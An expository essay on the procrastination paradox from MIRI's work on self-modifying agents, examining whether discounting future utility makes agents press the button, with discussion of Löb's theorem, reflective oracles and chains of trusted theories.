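# Does discounting the future resolve the procrastination paradox?

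## What is the procrastination paradox, and why does discounting look like the answer?

The procrastination paradox is a problem in decision theory and mathematical logic. An endless line of agents has a single task to do. Each agent leaves the task to its successor for a reason that looks valid, so nobody ever does it. The agents may be separate, or they may be one agent at successive moments. In the original papers, they are successive versions of a program that can rewrite its own code, because the researchers wanted to know when such a program could rely on its later versions.

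An obvious reply is that the agents are too patient. An agent that values a late success somewhat less than an early one has a reason to act now, which seems to be all the paradox leaves out. Whether this reply works depends on how the agents' reasoning goes wrong.

### The button problem

In the standard example, time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, and at each step one agent either presses a button or waits. If it waits, the next agent faces the same choice. The utility is 1 if any agent ever presses the button and 0 if they all wait. Timing makes no difference, so a press at step one billion counts as much as a press at step 0.

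Suppose also that every agent follows a cautious rule of pressing unless it has a good argument that waiting would turn out at least as well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) build their agent this way in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, with pressing as the safe default. In a slightly expanded version of their informal paradox, the agent at step 0 reasons as follows.

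1. Suppose I wait. My successor will then face the choice that I face now, and it will follow the same rule.
2. My successor will either press or wait.
3. If it presses, the utility is 1.
4. If it waits, it must have found a good argument that a press will come later still. I trust its reasoning as I trust my own, so a press will come later, and the utility is again 1.
5. In both cases the utility is 1. Waiting costs nothing, so I may wait.

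The agent waits. Nothing in the five lines depends on the step number, so the agent at every later step also waits, and nobody ever presses. The utility is 0, the only bad outcome, even though each agent followed a rule that was supposed to let it wait only when waiting was harmless.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the set-up, line 3 is trivial, and line 5 follows from the lines before it, so only line 4 needs examining. The good argument that the successor has found is this same argument, and its line 4 relies on the argument of the agent after that. Each agent expects a press because the next agent has a reason to expect one. This reasoning would be sound if the button stopped working after step 100. The agent at step 100 would have no successor to rely on and would press, so the hundred agents before it would have been right to wait. In the endless version, every agent has a successor to rely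 on.

Experience does not correct the mistake either. The belief that the button will be pressed later is false from the beginning, but no finite amount of waiting refutes it. An unpressed button at step 1,000 is just as compatible with a later press as it was at step 0.

If one accepts line 4, the argument shows only that waiting is no worse than pressing, which is a tie. Instructing the agent to break ties by pressing would be enough in this example. But the agent would still believe that a press will come whether or not it acts, so it would wait if waiting offered any small advantage.

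Fallenstein and Soares explain the paradox's name by analogy with a person who always plans to do some piece of work later. The analogy is loose. Wieber and Gollwitzer's *Overcoming Procrastination through Planning* describes human procrastination as putting off an action despite a strong intention and sufficient opportunity to carry it out, whereas the agent at the button waits because it concludes that waiting is fine.

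### Where the paradox came from

The paradox comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which held its sixth workshop on logic, probability and reflection in December 2013. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the participants wrote rough reports during the workshop and in the days just after it, as Fallenstein explains in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the seven reports, including *The Procrastination Paradox* by Yudkowsky (2013). Yudkowsky names Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong as the main contributors, and credits the central theorem to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. The version of the button story given above is from a paper that Fallenstein and Soares wrote the following year.

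These researchers mainly wanted to know how a program that can rewrite itself should decide whether a rewrite is a good idea. Fallenstein and Soares start from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent and its future versions are all parts of the environment. Such an agent cannot assume that its later versions will pursue its goals. It has to convince itself that they will, and the agent that Fallenstein and Soares study does this by proof. It departs from its fallback action only when it can prove that the alternative is at least as good.

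In this framework, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is still choosing a successor, one identical to its present self. Waiting to press the button is therefore a very simple case of self-modification, in which the agent leaves the task to a later version of itself and relies on that version's judgement.

An agent that creates a free-acting successor has to rely on the successor's judgement in general, not just about one decision. The mathematician Nik Weaver draws this distinction in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He argues that it is considerably harder for one agent to affirm in advance that every judgement a second agent might make about which actions are all right will be correct than to accept one such judgement. This general reliance matters even more when the successor is more capable than the agent that made it. In *Vingean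 Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask for reasoning about future versions that stays reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than the reasoner.

Without this kind of trust, an agent may be unable to justify even an obviously safe rewrite of itself, because it cannot show that its new version will act well on the proofs that the new version finds. It would then be stuck with its present code. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as the opposite failure to the paradox, in which too much trust lets an agent put off an important task, such as pressing the button, forever. They are looking for an amount of trust that avoids both failures, and they regard the problem as open.

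### Theories, soundness and self-trust

Explaining more exactly what is wrong with line 4 requires a few terms from logic. A theory is a set of axioms and rules from which an agent derives its proofs. One example is Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Consistency is a minimal requirement because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. So, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, a theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

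A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness is a stronger demand than consistency, as the button shows. Suppose nobody ever presses it, and take a theory with an axiom that a press occurs at some step and, for each step, an axiom that no press occurs at that step. This theory is consistent, because a proof can use only finitely many axioms, and any finite set of these axioms is compatible with a press at some later step. But the theory is not sound, because its first axiom is false.

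Similarly, the procrastinating agents can be consistent and still be wrong about whether a press will come. Before the workshop, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, remarks that these theories are consistent but unsound. The theorem in Yudkowsky's note shows that if each theory in an endless sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary natural numbers. They fit only "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra elements larger than any number one could reach by counting from 0. In the button problem, the promised press could happen at a step numbered by one of these extra elements, which no agent ever reaches.

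An agent has self-trust if it accepts that whatever its successor proves, or is certain of, is true. Line 4 of the argument applies this principle. For an agent that works by proofs, self-trust is a list of axioms, one for each statement φ, of the form "if the successor's theory proves φ, then φ." If the successor's theory is the agent's own, the full list makes that theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, even though most people would accept the same axioms about any theory they were willing to use.

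Fallenstein and Soares argue that the paradox can arise even without formal proofs, because the informal reasoning requires only enough trust in the successor. For example, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities in place of proofs, partly to avoid the difficulty with Löb's theorem, and Fallenstein found that the paradox arises there in almost the same form. So a remedy has to work both for agents that act only on proofs and for agents that maximise expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

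### The discounting reply

All of this assumed an agent that does not care when the button is pressed, which is an unusual assumption. Economists have assumed for about a century that people prefer earlier rewards to later ones. They represent this preference with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a factor of 0.9, which makes 0.9 units of utility now worth as much as one unit in the next period.

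Write γ for the discount factor, and q_n for the quality of the task at step n, which is the undiscounted value obtained if the agent at that step does it. Seen from step 0, acting at step n then has the present value

w_n = γ^n × q_n.

In the button problem, q_n is 1 at every step because one press is as good as another. With γ = 0.9, a press is worth 1 at step 0, 0.9 at step 1, 0.81 at step 2, about 0.35 at step 10, and about 0.005 at step 50. Without the discount, a press at any step would be worth 1, and only never pressing would be worth 0. Discounting makes a very late press worth almost as little as never pressing, which is closer to how one would want the agent to value a task it keeps putting off.

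The original work already includes discounting. Orseau and Ring's framework multiplies the reward at each step by a discount factor and requires these factors to have a finite sum. Fallenstein and Soares leave the factors out when they describe the button, but bring them back later in one of their partial solutions for agents that act on proofs.

The proposed answer is to give the agent a discount factor γ below 1, so that pressing the button now is worth 1 and leaving a successor to press it is worth at most γ. Waiting loses at least 1 − γ even if the successor is perfectly reliable, so the agent presses.

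But an agent that rewrites itself may well expect its successor to do the task better than it can. If γ is 0.9 and the successor would do the task 20 per cent better, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, compared with 1 for acting now, so the agent again has a reason to wait.

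## Why does a discount factor make an agent press when its successor is no better?

Suppose for now that every successor is exactly as good at the task as the agent before it, so q_n is 1 at every step. Then pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most γ, whatever the successor does. The discounting reply rests on this comparison. Decision theorists would say that pressing dominates waiting, meaning that it is better however the uncertain facts turn out.

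With γ = 0.99, an agent that gives its successor a 50 per cent chance of pressing at the next step, and expects no press otherwise, values waiting at 0.495. At 90 per cent, it values waiting at 0.891, and at complete confidence, 0.99. The probability of a later press can't exceed 1, so no amount of trust makes waiting as good as pressing now, which is worth 1. Without the discount, the three values would be 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and waiting would tie with pressing at complete confidence.

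The discount doesn't affect line 4 of the procrastinating argument, so the agent can still believe that its successor reasons well and that a press will come later. But a press by the successor is now worth 0.99, and a press after that is worth at most 0.9801, so the conclusion in line 5, that waiting loses no value, no longer follows.

At every step, pressing now is worth more than pressing one step later. Seen from step 0, a press at step 1,000 is worth only about 0.00004, but a press at step 1,001 is worth 1 per cent less. An agent that found the button unpressed at step 1,000 would therefore press it.

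### The value equation

Let V_n be the best value obtainable from step n onwards if nobody has pressed yet, measured at step n, so that an immediate press always counts as 1. The agent can take 1 now or leave the problem to its successor, whose best value is V_(n+1) and comes one step later:

V_n = max(1, γ × V_(n+1)).

This is a small case of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision problem in terms of its value one step later.

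With γ = 1, setting V_n to 1 at every step satisfies the equation. These values are correct, because an agent at any step can get 1 by pressing and can never get more. But they don't determine what the agent does, since pressing yields 1 and waiting yields V_(n+1), which is also 1. If the agent may choose either of two tied actions, it can wait at every step and get 0, the worst possible result, even though each wait is optimal according to the equation.

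The undiscounted equation has other solutions. For example, V_n = 5 at every step satisfies it, since the larger of 1 and 5 is 5. An agent with these values would strictly prefer to wait, because it expects five units from waiting, even though no press could deliver them. The equation relates each value only to the next, so values that are wrong by the same amount at every step can still satisfy it.

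With γ below 1, such an error has to grow at every step. If V_n is greater than 1, it must equal γ × V_(n+1), so V_(n+1) is V_n divided by γ, which is larger still. With γ = 0.99, a value of 1.01 now would require a value above 2 after 68 steps and above 100 after 458 steps. These solutions are impossible because no press is worth more than 1. The only bounded solution is V_n = 1 at every step. Waiting then yields 0.99 and pressing yields 1, so the agent has to press.

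Unlike a tie-breaking rule, a discount also makes the agent press when waiting earns a small reward. Suppose the agent at step 0 gets a bonus of 0.001 for waiting, the agent at step 1 gets half of that, and so on. Undiscounted agents that are certain of a later press wait forever and collect 0.002 in total instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, delaying the press by one step loses 0.01, which is more than the 0.001 bonus, so the agent at step 0 presses.

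A larger bonus can make the discounted agent wait forever, but only when waiting forever is the better outcome. Pressing now is worth 1. If each step of waiting brings a bonus b, waiting one step and then pressing is worth b + γ, which is more than 1 exactly when b > 1 − γ. Never pressing is worth b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 under the same condition.

### Why probabilities do not break the tie

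In Yudkowsky's original version, the agents rely on proofs. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, showed that agents that use probabilities do no better without a discount. Pressing now and waiting are tied only if the agent is completely certain of a later press. Any doubt would make waiting worth less than 1, so the agent would press, but agents whose beliefs about one another are consistent cannot have that doubt.

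Her version uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) for programs that need to predict each other. If two programs try to do this by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. Instead, each can ask the oracle whether the probability that machine M returns 1 is greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

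The oracle avoids contradictions because it can answer at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine's probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

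Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to build agents that maximise expected utility. An agent with two actions queries the oracle to find out which has the higher expected utility. If the two are tied, the agent may take either.

Taylor described the button problem with two machines for each step i:

- A_i returns 1 if agent i presses the button.
- B_i returns 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it.

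Agent i has to press if the probability that B_(i+1) returns 1 is less than 1. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent may press or not. B_i should return 1 whenever A_i or B_(i+1) does, but it cannot simply run B_(i+1), which would have to run B_(i+2), and so on forever. Instead, it uses the oracle to produce a random bit that is 1 with the same probability that B_(i+1) returns 1. It queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 0.5, then tosses a fair coin. On heads, it returns 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it queries the oracle about 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, and tosses again. It continues this way, halving the interval each time, until a coin lands heads. For a probability of 0.7, the answers begin yes, no, yes, yes, so the chance of returning 1 is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 0.7.

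Suppose that some B_i returns 1 with probability less than 1. Since B_i returns 1 whenever B_(i+1) does, B_(i+1) also returns 1 with probability less than 1. Agent i then has to press, which makes B_i certain to return 1 and contradicts the supposition. So every B_i returns 1 with probability 1.

But this puts every agent in a tie, where the rules don't constrain what A_i does. It is consistent for all the agents to press, for each to toss a coin, or for none ever to press. If none ever presses, B_i returns 1 with the same probability as B_(i+1), and that probability can be 1 at every step. The oracle then reports that a press is certain when no agent will ever press, which is the same failure as in Christiano's probabilistic system.

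Each B_i gets its probability from the next one, but the chain is infinite, so there is no last B_i whose probability could fix the others.

To add a discount to Taylor's machines, we can replace B_i with a machine D_i that returns 1 if agent i presses. If agent i waits, the probability that D_i returns 1 is γ times the probability that D_(i+1) does. The probability that D_i returns 1 is then the discounted value of the situation at step i. With γ = 0.99, pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent never faces a tie and the oracle has to direct it to press. The oracle also can no longer report a press that never comes. If all the agents waited, the probability for D_0 would be 0.99 times the probability for D_1, 0.9801 times the probability for D_2, and so on. It would be smaller than every power of 0.99, so it would be 0.

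### Continuous utility and the search for a proof

Fallenstein suggested a more general remedy, which Taylor reported with her construction. It requires utility to be a continuous function of the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make very little difference. That is, for any ε > 0, there is a step N such that any two sequences of actions that agree up to step N differ in utility by less than ε.

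The undiscounted button fails this condition. A line of agents that never presses has utility 0, and a line that first presses at step N + 1 has utility 1, however large N is, even though the two lines agree up to step N. With a discount factor γ, their utilities differ by only γ^(N+1). For γ = 0.99, this difference falls below 0.01 once the two lines agree for 459 steps.

Continuity also follows from requiring that a program be able to compute the utility. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on whether agents need utility functions defined over whole worlds, points out that such a program can read only finitely many facts about a world before it stops, so the remaining facts can make only a small difference. The essay uses the procrastination paradox as its example of a simple utility function that breaks this rule. Even after reading a million steps of waiting, a program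 cannot compute the utility, because it depends on whether the button is ever pressed.

Taylor thought one could "probably" prove that agents with a continuous utility function, such as a discounted one, act optimally, but she was unsure whether one should want such a function. No later proof about her button machines has turned up. The closest result is a theorem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016). It covers agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and whose discount factors have a finite sum. According to the theorem, if a machine with a reflective oracle can simulate an environment, such a machine can also follow an optimal policy in it, meaning a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest possible expected value.

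Their proof works out the best value obtainable by step m and then lets m grow. Since no reward is more than 1, rewards after step m can add at most the sum of the remaining discount factors, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The method would give no useful bound for the undiscounted button, because the whole value of 1 might still be to come after any number of steps.

Leike and colleagues then use the oracle to compare the values of two actions. If the values are equal, they accept either answer, because both actions are optimal. This step fails for the undiscounted button, where waiting always has the same value as pressing, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. With a discount, an agent that always chooses an action with the best value obtains that value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025)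 proves the theorem again with the same bound on the remainder and extends it to agents with more than two actions.

These theorems show that an optimal policy exists and that a machine with the oracle can follow it, but not that every agent that trusts its successors is optimal. The best value in the proofs comes from planning all of the agent's future actions, whereas each agent at the button chooses only its own action and predicts what its successors will do.

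Results are mixed for agents that predict their own later behaviour. Such an agent is optimal if its beliefs about its environment and its later choices are exactly right and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. Wyeth (2025) sketches the reason in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. One can expand the agent's value one step at a time to any finite depth, and the result is at least as good as any plan of that length. The argument that V_n = 1 is unique uses the same kind of expansion.

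Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is merely very confident in the right description of its later choices, but he now marks this theorem as broken. The proof fails because an agent can undervalue actions it does not expect to take. His example is a good swimmer who wants to reach another island but stays put because it is not sure it would choose to swim once in the water. This error does no harm in the discounted button problem with equal successors, because distrusting the successor only makes waiting look worse.

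In general, though, the error can be permanent. Some agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on learned predictions of their own behaviour after that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for some environments and initial beliefs, such an agent never comes to act like an optimal planner with an unlimited horizon. Taylor's conjecture therefore needs more than continuity to cover agents that must learn what their later selves will do. The dominance argument in the button case avoids this problem because it holds for any beliefs about the successor.

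### Strict loss and the vanishing tail

Discounting has two effects in these arguments. First, each delay lowers the present value of pressing, which is all that the dominance argument uses. Second, the best present value still obtainable after step n shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof by Leike and colleagues depends on this second effect, the vanishing tail. With equal successors, a discount factor below 1 guarantees both effects. Other payoffs can produce one without the other, as these sequences of present values show.

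| Present values w_0, w_1, w_2, … | Does every delay lose value? | Does the tail vanish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | No | No | All agents may wait forever |
| 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, … (approaching 0.5) | Yes | No | Agent 0 acts |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … (halving from then on) | No | Yes | Agents 0 and 1 may wait; agent 2 acts if they do |
| 1, 1.08, 0.972, 0.875, … (falling by a tenth each step) | No | Yes | Agent 0 waits; agent 1 acts |

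In the sequence that approaches 0.5, a very late success keeps half of its original value, so the utility is not continuous. The agent at step 0 still acts, because every alternative is worse. When successors are no better than the agent before them, a strict loss from delay is enough to make an agent act, regardless of how much success is worth in the distant future.

The sequence that begins with three 1s has the same kind of tie as the original button. Agents 0 and 1 lose nothing by waiting, so both may wait. But agent 2 can get 1 by acting and at most 0.5 by waiting, so it acts, and the tie does no harm because it ends there.

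A vanishing tail always limits waiting in this way. Suppose acting at step n has a positive present value w_n. Because the tail vanishes, there is a later step N from which every success is worth less than w_n. The agent at step n can justify waiting only if it expects somebody to act before step N. This leaves finitely many steps, so at least one of them has the highest value. The agent at the last of these best steps has only worse options after it, so it acts. If every agent waited, each would have to expect a success worth at least w_n, but no such success remains for the agents after step N.

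The last sequence in the table is the earlier example, in which the successor at step 1 is 20 per cent better, enough to outweigh a discount factor of 0.9, and there is no further improvement after that. The agent at step 0 waits, so the dominance argument no longer applies. The agent at step 1 can get 1.08 by acting, while its successor could get only 0.972, so it acts and the wait lasts one step.

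## Does discounting also work for an agent that acts only on proofs?

For an agent that acts only on proofs, the effect of a discount depends on what its theory can prove, especially about its successor's theory. An agent that maximises expected value presses the discounted button because pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most γ, which is less than 1. A proof-based agent could still justify waiting if its theory were inconsistent, because such a theory would prove even that 0.9 is at least 1.

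### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares build their agent from three parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation the agent might make. A suggester, which may be very capable but which nobody fully trusts, looks for a better action. It returns either an error or an action with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

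The agent needs only a definition of expected utility in the language of its theory. It never has to calculate the value, because the verifier only checks that each line of the proof follows the rules. If everything the theory proves is true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Now suppose that the suggested action is a rewrite, after which a successor of the same design will take over, with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory. The present agent can approve the rewrite if its theory proves three things:

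1. The value of the rewrite is the average of what the successor will get, over the observations it might make.
2. If the successor always used its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the present agent's fallback action.
3. The successor will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.

The first two are assumptions about the environment. The third concerns the successor's reasoning, and the agent can prove most of it by reading the successor's code. The successor will either take its fallback action, in which case there is nothing to prove, or take another action because it has found a valid proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback. Then the agent knows that the successor's theory proves this inequality, but it still has to show that the inequality is true. It can't check the proof, because the successor has not found it yet.

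To close this gap, the agent's theory needs the self-trust schema, which line 4 of the informal argument relied on. The schema is the list of axioms of the form "if the successor's theory proves φ, then φ". With these axioms, the three claims give the proof that the verifier requires.

In the button problem, the fallback action is to press, and waiting leaves the same agent with the same choice one step later. Without a discount, a successor would get 1 for pressing, just as the present agent would, so the second claim holds. If the agent's theory has the schema for itself, the theory proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and the agent waits.

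### Löb's theorem

No consistent theory can have the full schema for itself. When φ is "0 = 1", the schema implies that the theory does not prove 0 = 1, so the theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot do this if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

Keeping only the instances of the schema that the agent needs does not help. By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps.

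1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom, and call the result U. Then U proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to T cannot produce a contradiction. U can follow this reasoning, so U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, U is inconsistent. T together with "not φ" therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

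For the button, φ is "waiting is at least as good as pressing". The argument for procrastinating needs only this instance of the schema, but a theory with this instance proves φ regardless of the facts about the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the instances needed in the general case would be just as damaging, because the theory could then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, which makes the fallback policy the worst policy possible.

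Suppose instead that the agent and its successor both use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. ZFC does not have the schema for itself, so the argument for waiting fails at line 4 and the agent presses. If ZFC is sound, no other argument for waiting can succeed. All the agents are alike, so if one found a proof that waiting was as good as pressing, they would all find it and wait, making the proved statement false.

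But the agent presses the button only because it cannot trust its successor. The same lack of trust, known as the Löbian obstacle, would make it reject even obviously safe rewrites. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes Löb's theorem as a serious obstacle to earlier work on agents that need proofs, and studies agents that maximise expected utility instead.

A simple way around the theorem is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be ZFC, and let each T_(n+1) be T_n plus the schema for T_n. An agent that uses T_7 can then approve a successor that uses T_6, and so on. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a certain very large infinite set. In the button problem, the agents with T_7 to T_1 may all wait, but the agent with T_0 has no weaker theory to rely on, so it presses. Each agent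 is justified in relying on the next because the chain ends, as it did when the button stopped working after step 100. However, an agent that starts with T_7 can justify only seven rewrites this way, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

### Endless chains of theories

To allow any number of rewrites, the chain of theories has to continue forever, with each T_n trusting T_(n+1). The most direct definition takes T_n to be Peano arithmetic plus the full schema for T_(n+1). Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that a circular definition of this kind has only one solution. Here the solution is the chain in which every theory proves everything, so the direct definition gives inconsistent theories. That chain fits the definition because if T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, then T_n, which accepts whatever T_(n+1) proves, also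 proves 0 = 1.

A small change makes the theories consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes a chain of this kind that Albert Visser published in 1988. In the paper's version, T_n has the full schema for T_(n+1) unless some number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), in which case T_n is only a basic theory of arithmetic. If ZF is consistent, the exception never applies and each theory has the schema for the next one.

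These theories are consistent but not sound. Each proves at least one false statement of the form "there is a number with this checkable property", such as the statement that ZF contains a contradiction. If ZF did contain a contradiction, the chain of trust would end at some step, and relying on it would have been justified at every earlier step. In reality there is no such step, just as no one ever presses the button in the button problem.

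The 2013 theorem in Yudkowsky's note shows that a chain with this much trust cannot be sound. The theories in such a chain have only nonstandard models, which means that every number system in which all their axioms hold contains extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones.

Let c be one of these extra numbers. It is larger than every ordinary number, and so are c − 1, c − 2 and c − 1,000, because subtracting an ordinary number from c never gives an ordinary number. Suppose the agents' theories describe a world in which the button is pressed at step c. From step 0, the press is c steps away. From step 1,000, it is c − 1,000 steps away, which is still more than any ordinary number. Each agent can therefore prove, without contradiction, that a press will come later. But every agent acts at an ordinary step, so none of them ever presses the button.

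### What a discounted goal requires

Fallenstein and Soares then add a discount. Let u_t(a) be the expected utility that arrives t steps from now if the agent takes action a now, and let f be the fallback action. All these utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let d_t be the weight on utility that arrives after t steps, where the weights have a finite sum. With a constant discount factor, d_t is γ^t. The suggester now has to prove the following inequality, which keeps its number from their paper:

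(9) Σ d_t × u_t(a) ≥ Σ d_t × u_t(f), with both sums over all t.

They show that (9) is equivalent to a statement about finite sums of utilities:

(10) For all numbers m and k, Σ_(t≤m) d_t × u_t(a) + Σ_(t>m) d_t ≥ Σ_(t≤k) d_t × u_t(f).

The left side of (10) adds the utility of action a up to step m to the maximum utility, 1, at every later step. The right side includes only the utility of the fallback action f up to step k. So the left side is at least the full value of a, and the right side is at most the full value of f. Therefore, if (9) is true, so is (10).

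For the other direction, let m and k grow. The weights have a finite sum, so the amount (10) adds for the steps after m shrinks to zero. The left side approaches the full value of a and the right side approaches the full value of f, which gives (9). Both directions need the bounds on utility. If the quality of the task grew without bound, a maximum of 1 per step would no longer cover the steps after m.

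If a program can compute the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights as exact fractions, it can also check (10) for any particular m and k. It finds the infinite sum of the weights after step m by subtracting the first m + 1 weights from the total. So (10) is a Π1 statement, because it has the form "for every pair of numbers, this checkable condition holds", and a single pair that fails the check would refute it.

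With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to 10. If a press yields a utility of 1 at the step where it happens, the fallback action of pressing now is worth 1. If all the agents wait, the utility up to step m is 0, so the left side of (10) is the sum of the weights after step m. This sum is about 1.09 for m = 20 and about 0.98 for m = 21, so (10) fails for m = 21 and k = 0. Twenty-two steps without a press, from step 0 to step 21, are therefore enough to refute the claim that waiting was as good as pressing. If the next agent presses, waiting is worth 0.9, and (10) fails at m = 43, when the left side first falls below 1.

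The undiscounted agents believe that the button will be pressed at some step, and no amount of waiting could refute that belief. Discounting replaces it with a claim that, if false, can be refuted in finitely many steps.

This means that the agent's theory has to be consistent but need not be sound. Suppose that a consistent theory extending Peano arithmetic proved (9) for waiting when (9) was false. It would also prove (10), which would fail for some m and k. Peano arithmetic can verify that failure by calculation, so the theory would also prove the negation of (10) and be inconsistent. For the same reason, no consistent extension of Peano arithmetic proves a false Π1 statement. So if utilities are computable and discounted, pressing is the fallback action, and the agent's successors are no better than itself, the agent presses as long as its theory is consistent, even if it uses one of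 Visser's unsound theories.

Discounting also rules out an assumption behind the argument for waiting, that the successor's fallback action is at least as good as the agent's own. With γ = 0.9, a press by an equally good successor is worth only 0.9 to the present agent. If the agent trusts its successor to do at least as well as the successor's fallback action, it can therefore conclude only that waiting is worth at least 0.9.

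If the successor would do the task 20 per cent better, its press is worth 1.08, and an agent that trusts it can justify waiting. The discounted agent can therefore press the button without self-trust, but may need it to leave the task to a better successor.

### A chain of sound theories for discounted goals

The schema for every statement φ is more than an agent with target (9) needs. Since (9) is equivalent to a Π1 statement, it is enough for the agent to trust its successor's proofs of Π1 statements. Fallenstein's note describes an endless chain of sound theories that have this amount of trust. He developed it with Paul Christiano, and its theories are

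T_n = Peano arithmetic + "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_(n+1) is consistent".

For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decide whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent.

The condition about ZFC is always met, but it prevents Peano arithmetic from proving in a single argument that every theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next. Fallenstein notes that if Peano arithmetic could prove this, T_0 would be inconsistent, by reasoning like that of Löb's theorem. Peano arithmetic can still verify each link separately, but not all of them at once, because that would require it to prove the consistency of ZFC.

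His proof that the theories are consistent begins by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some smallest number n encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of T_n has no effect, so T_n proves exactly what Peano arithmetic proves. T_(n−1) then amounts to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on down to T_0. ZFC proves that every theory in such a finite sequence is consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent.

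Equivalently, if T_0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Suppose T_0 were inconsistent. ZFC could confirm this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T_0 is too. The later theories in the chain are then consistent as well, because if T_(n+1) were inconsistent, T_n could prove both this and that T_(n+1) is consistent, so T_n would be inconsistent too.

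T_n is also sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The only axiom it adds to Peano arithmetic is a conditional statement about the consistency of T_(n+1), and that axiom is true because T_(n+1) is consistent.

Each theory in the chain also proves that the next one's Π1 theorems are true. If T_(n+1) proved a false Π1 statement, it could also prove the statement's negation by calculating a counterexample, so it would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T_n, which also proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. So for every Π1 statement φ, T_n proves "if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ".

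Some goals have the right form without a discount. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a program can check whether the world still exists at time t. Finding the world destroyed at any one time would refute the claim that the goal has been met. The goal of pressing the button at some time does not have this form, but a discount allows an agent to use the chain for it.

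With the discounted target (9), an agent that uses T_n can show that if a later version proves (9) in T_(n+1), then (9) is true. Fallenstein and Soares say that this step leads to a result like their earlier one about approving a successor, but they omit the details of the proof for lack of space.

The theories become weaker along the chain, since T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves and also the consistency of T_(n+1), which T_(n+1) cannot prove. But logicians measure the strength of theories with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever. Fallenstein concludes that, on any sensible measure of this kind, the theories all have the same strength from some point on. An agent can therefore keep handing over to successors with theories of similar strength, and it does not run out of theories as the agent with T_7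 did.

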